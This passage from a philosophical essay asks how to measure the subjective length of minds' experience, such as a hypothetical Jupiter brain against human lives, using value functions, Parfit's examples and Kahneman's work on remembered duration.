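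The lost information matters when we choose between gambles. Suppose a woman values experience by the logarithm and is neutral about risks to value. She can have a certain human life of eighty years, or a one-in-a-thousand chance of a Jupiter year and otherwise nothing. The gamble averages 10^31 equal-value years, but its expected value to her is only 0.113, against 6.3 for the eighty years. If she maximised her expected number of subjective years, she would choose the gamble, which is much worse by her own values.

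The curve also causes problems in practice, even though it cancels out in the algebra. If we didn't know the operations count and had to rely on the woman's judgements of value, small errors in those judgements would cause large errors in the number of human years she considered equal to the Jupiter year. Under the logarithm, overestimating the value of the Jupiter year by 1% would more than double that number, and overestimating it by 10% would multiply it by about 2,500. Under the bounded function, the value of every human life longer than about a million years is within a thousandth of the maximum, so she could hardly tell a million years from 10^34.

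### When no human life is long enough

To give value some work to do, we have to let the functions differ. The evaluator might think that a Jupiter brain has experiences of a kind no human can have, which more human years could not replace. So we drop the assumption that value depends only on brain-years. Let *n* human years be worth 1001*n*/(*n* + 1000), as before, but let her value the Jupiter brain's experience separately. If she gives it a value of *V*, the equal-value definition makes it last

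*n* = 1000*V*/(1001 − *V*)

subjective years.

Suppose that each clock year of the Jupiter brain is worth 500 to her, with no diminishing returns. One clock year then lasts 998 subjective years. Two measured together are worth 1,000 and last a million subjective years, but measuring them separately and adding the results gives only 1,996. About seventeen and a half hours into the third year, the total value reaches 1,001, and from then on no number of human years equals it. Under this definition, the subjective lengths of separate periods may not sum to the length of the whole, and some minds have no defined number of subjective years.

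In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) call one good "weakly superior" to another if some amount of it is better than any amount of the other, and "strongly superior" if *any* amount of it is. The equal-value definition requires the opposite, which they call the Archimedean property, meaning that for any amount of one good, some amount of the other is at least as good. In our example, a Jupiter brain's experience is weakly superior to a human's, because a few years of it outrank every possible human life.

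In the best-known example, Derek Parfit imagined choosing between a Century of Ecstasy, a hundred years of extremely high quality, and a Drab Eternity, an endless life whose only good things are muzak and potatoes. He thought every day of the drab life would have some value for him, but no amount of this value could be as good as the century. The equal-value definition therefore couldn't give the century a length in drab years.

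Diminishing returns make this kind of superiority easier to understand. As Knutsson explains, if the values of two goods approach different limits, enough of the good with the higher limit is better than any amount of the other. Similarly, on Forethought's saturation view, lives barely worth living can supply only a tiny part of the possible variety of experience, so no number of them can match a world of rich and varied lives.

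Two clock years of the Jupiter brain's experience, worth 1,000, are equivalent to a million human years. Slightly more than two, worth 1,001, have no equivalent in human years, although they are worth only a tenth of 1% more. The lack of an equivalent therefore doesn't imply that the Jupiter brain's experience is infinitely valuable.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a more general result. If one type of good is weakly superior to another, and a long series of slight worsenings leads from the better type to the worse, then some type in the series must be weakly superior to another that is only marginally worse. This would undermine the plan of enlarging a woman gradually and multiplying together the rates she gives at each stage. Suppose *n* years before one enlargement are worth 1001*n*/(*n* + 1000), and the enlargement raises the value of any number of years by 1%. More than 100,000 enlarged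 years would then be better than any number of the earlier ones. She could still give a rate for a single year, but no rate would hold for all lengths of life.

### Can we repair the definition?

One repair is to value every year as if it were the mind's first. Under the logarithm, the Jupiter brain then lives 113 subjective years per clock year and a person lives one, so both totals add up from one year to the next. But we could just as well start afresh every day, which gives the Jupiter brain about 26,500 subjective years per clock year, or every second, which gives it 1.9 billion. As the periods get shorter, the figure approaches 10^34, because the logarithm is almost a straight line near zero. The choice of period determines how much effect the curve has, and the woman's preferences give us no basis for choosing one.

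A fixed baseline also ignores how earlier years can change the value of later ones. Bleichrodt describes a study by Sutherland and colleagues (1982) in which most people preferred three months of life to immediate death, even in very poor states of health. For the worst states, however, most preferred immediate death to eight years. If every three-month period had the same positive value as the first, eight years would be thirty-two times as good as three months, and far better than immediate death.

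We could instead use marginal rates. We would ask how much extra human life the woman would accept in place of a small extra amount of time as a Jupiter brain, given the length of the human life she is already sure of. This always gives a number, because a further human year always adds something, however little. With human years worth 1001*n*/(*n* + 1000), the value of a little more human life is 1,001,000/(*n* + 1000)² per year. If a Jupiter year is worth 500, spread evenly over the year, the rate is:

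- about 500 human years per clock year if she has no human life to count;
- about 580 if she has eighty years;
- about 2,000 if she has a thousand;
- about 50,000 if she has nine thousand.

The marginal rate helps someone decide whether to make a small exchange. But it gives the Jupiter brain's experience no fixed length, since the same minute counts as a hundred times longer for an evaluator with nine thousand human years than for one with none. If one function applies to both kinds of life and the evaluator starts from the same baseline in each, the curve cancels out again, and the rate is always 10^34.

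A more promising repair applies diminishing returns to the size of a mind but not to the length of its life. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, give a theoretical reason for treating length differently. They assume three things about the total value of an experience to the person who has it: adding a period that feels neither good nor bad doesn't change the total, making a moment feel better never lowers it, and replacing one part with a better part raises it, whatever comes before or after. They prove that these assumptions hold exactly when we can rank experiences by converting how good each moment feels into a value and adding up those values over time. The conversion can have diminishing returns, but a constant pleasure that lasts twice as long still counts twice as much.

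Their theorem is about how good moments feel, but we can apply its form to how much processing they involve. Let *s* be the processing a mind does in one subjective year, measured in brain-years, and let *g*(*s*) be the value of such a year. The total value is *g*(*s*) × *N*, where *N* is the number of subjective years. If *g*(*s*) = log₂(1 + *s*), a human life of eighty years has a value of 80. The emulation at a thousand times human speed has a value of 1,000, because it does only one brain-year of processing in each of its subjective years.

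The Jupiter brain's total value depends on how we measure its speed. If we go by how fast its parts switch, it lives a billion subjective years per clock year, each with 10^25 brain-years of processing, and the total is 83 billion. If we go by the pace of its whole thoughts, it lives 0.03 subjective years and the total is 3.5. We have to know *N* before we can calculate either total, so this repair can't use value to define length. It also doesn't solve the problem of division, since two half-sized minds at the same speed would together still have nearly twice the value of the whole.

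The assumption that we can replace one part of a life without considering the rest is open to doubt. Whether someone would enjoy a strenuous afternoon walk depends on whether she spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues reply that how good the walk feels at each moment already reflects the tennis. But *Back to Kahneman*, a later response to their paper, argues that it may be hard to find stretches of life that meet their conditions. Kahneman and colleagues also assume that a person uses the same scale of pleasure throughout her life, and concede that this is likely to fail when we compare her experiences as a baby with those as an adult. A woman who became a Jupiter brain would change far more than a baby does in growing up.

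People's choices also often ignore length. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter trial and more. Most could correctly say which had lasted longer, but they seem to have chosen the memory they disliked less. A woman who looked back on a year as a Jupiter brain might similarly judge it by its best moments and its end, and her valuation would then be a poor measure of how much experience the year contained.

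The remaining repair is to report length, richness and value separately. Kahneman and colleagues similarly recommend asking people to estimate a remembered episode's duration and average pleasantness separately. Wakker would likewise have analysts use a patient's full utility function to make decisions and healthy-years equivalents only to explain the results, since patients understand "9.5 healthy years" better than "a utility of 0.97".

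For the Jupiter brain, such a report might give a length of eleven subjective days, measured by the pace of its whole thoughts, a richness that nobody yet knows how to measure, and, for an evaluator who values experience logarithmically, a value 113 times that of a single human year. A court could use the length without deciding how good the days were, and someone choosing between lives could use the value without calling it a duration. But we can no longer rank every mind on a single scale. If one mind lives longer and another has richer experience, we can't determine from the report which has more subjective years overall.
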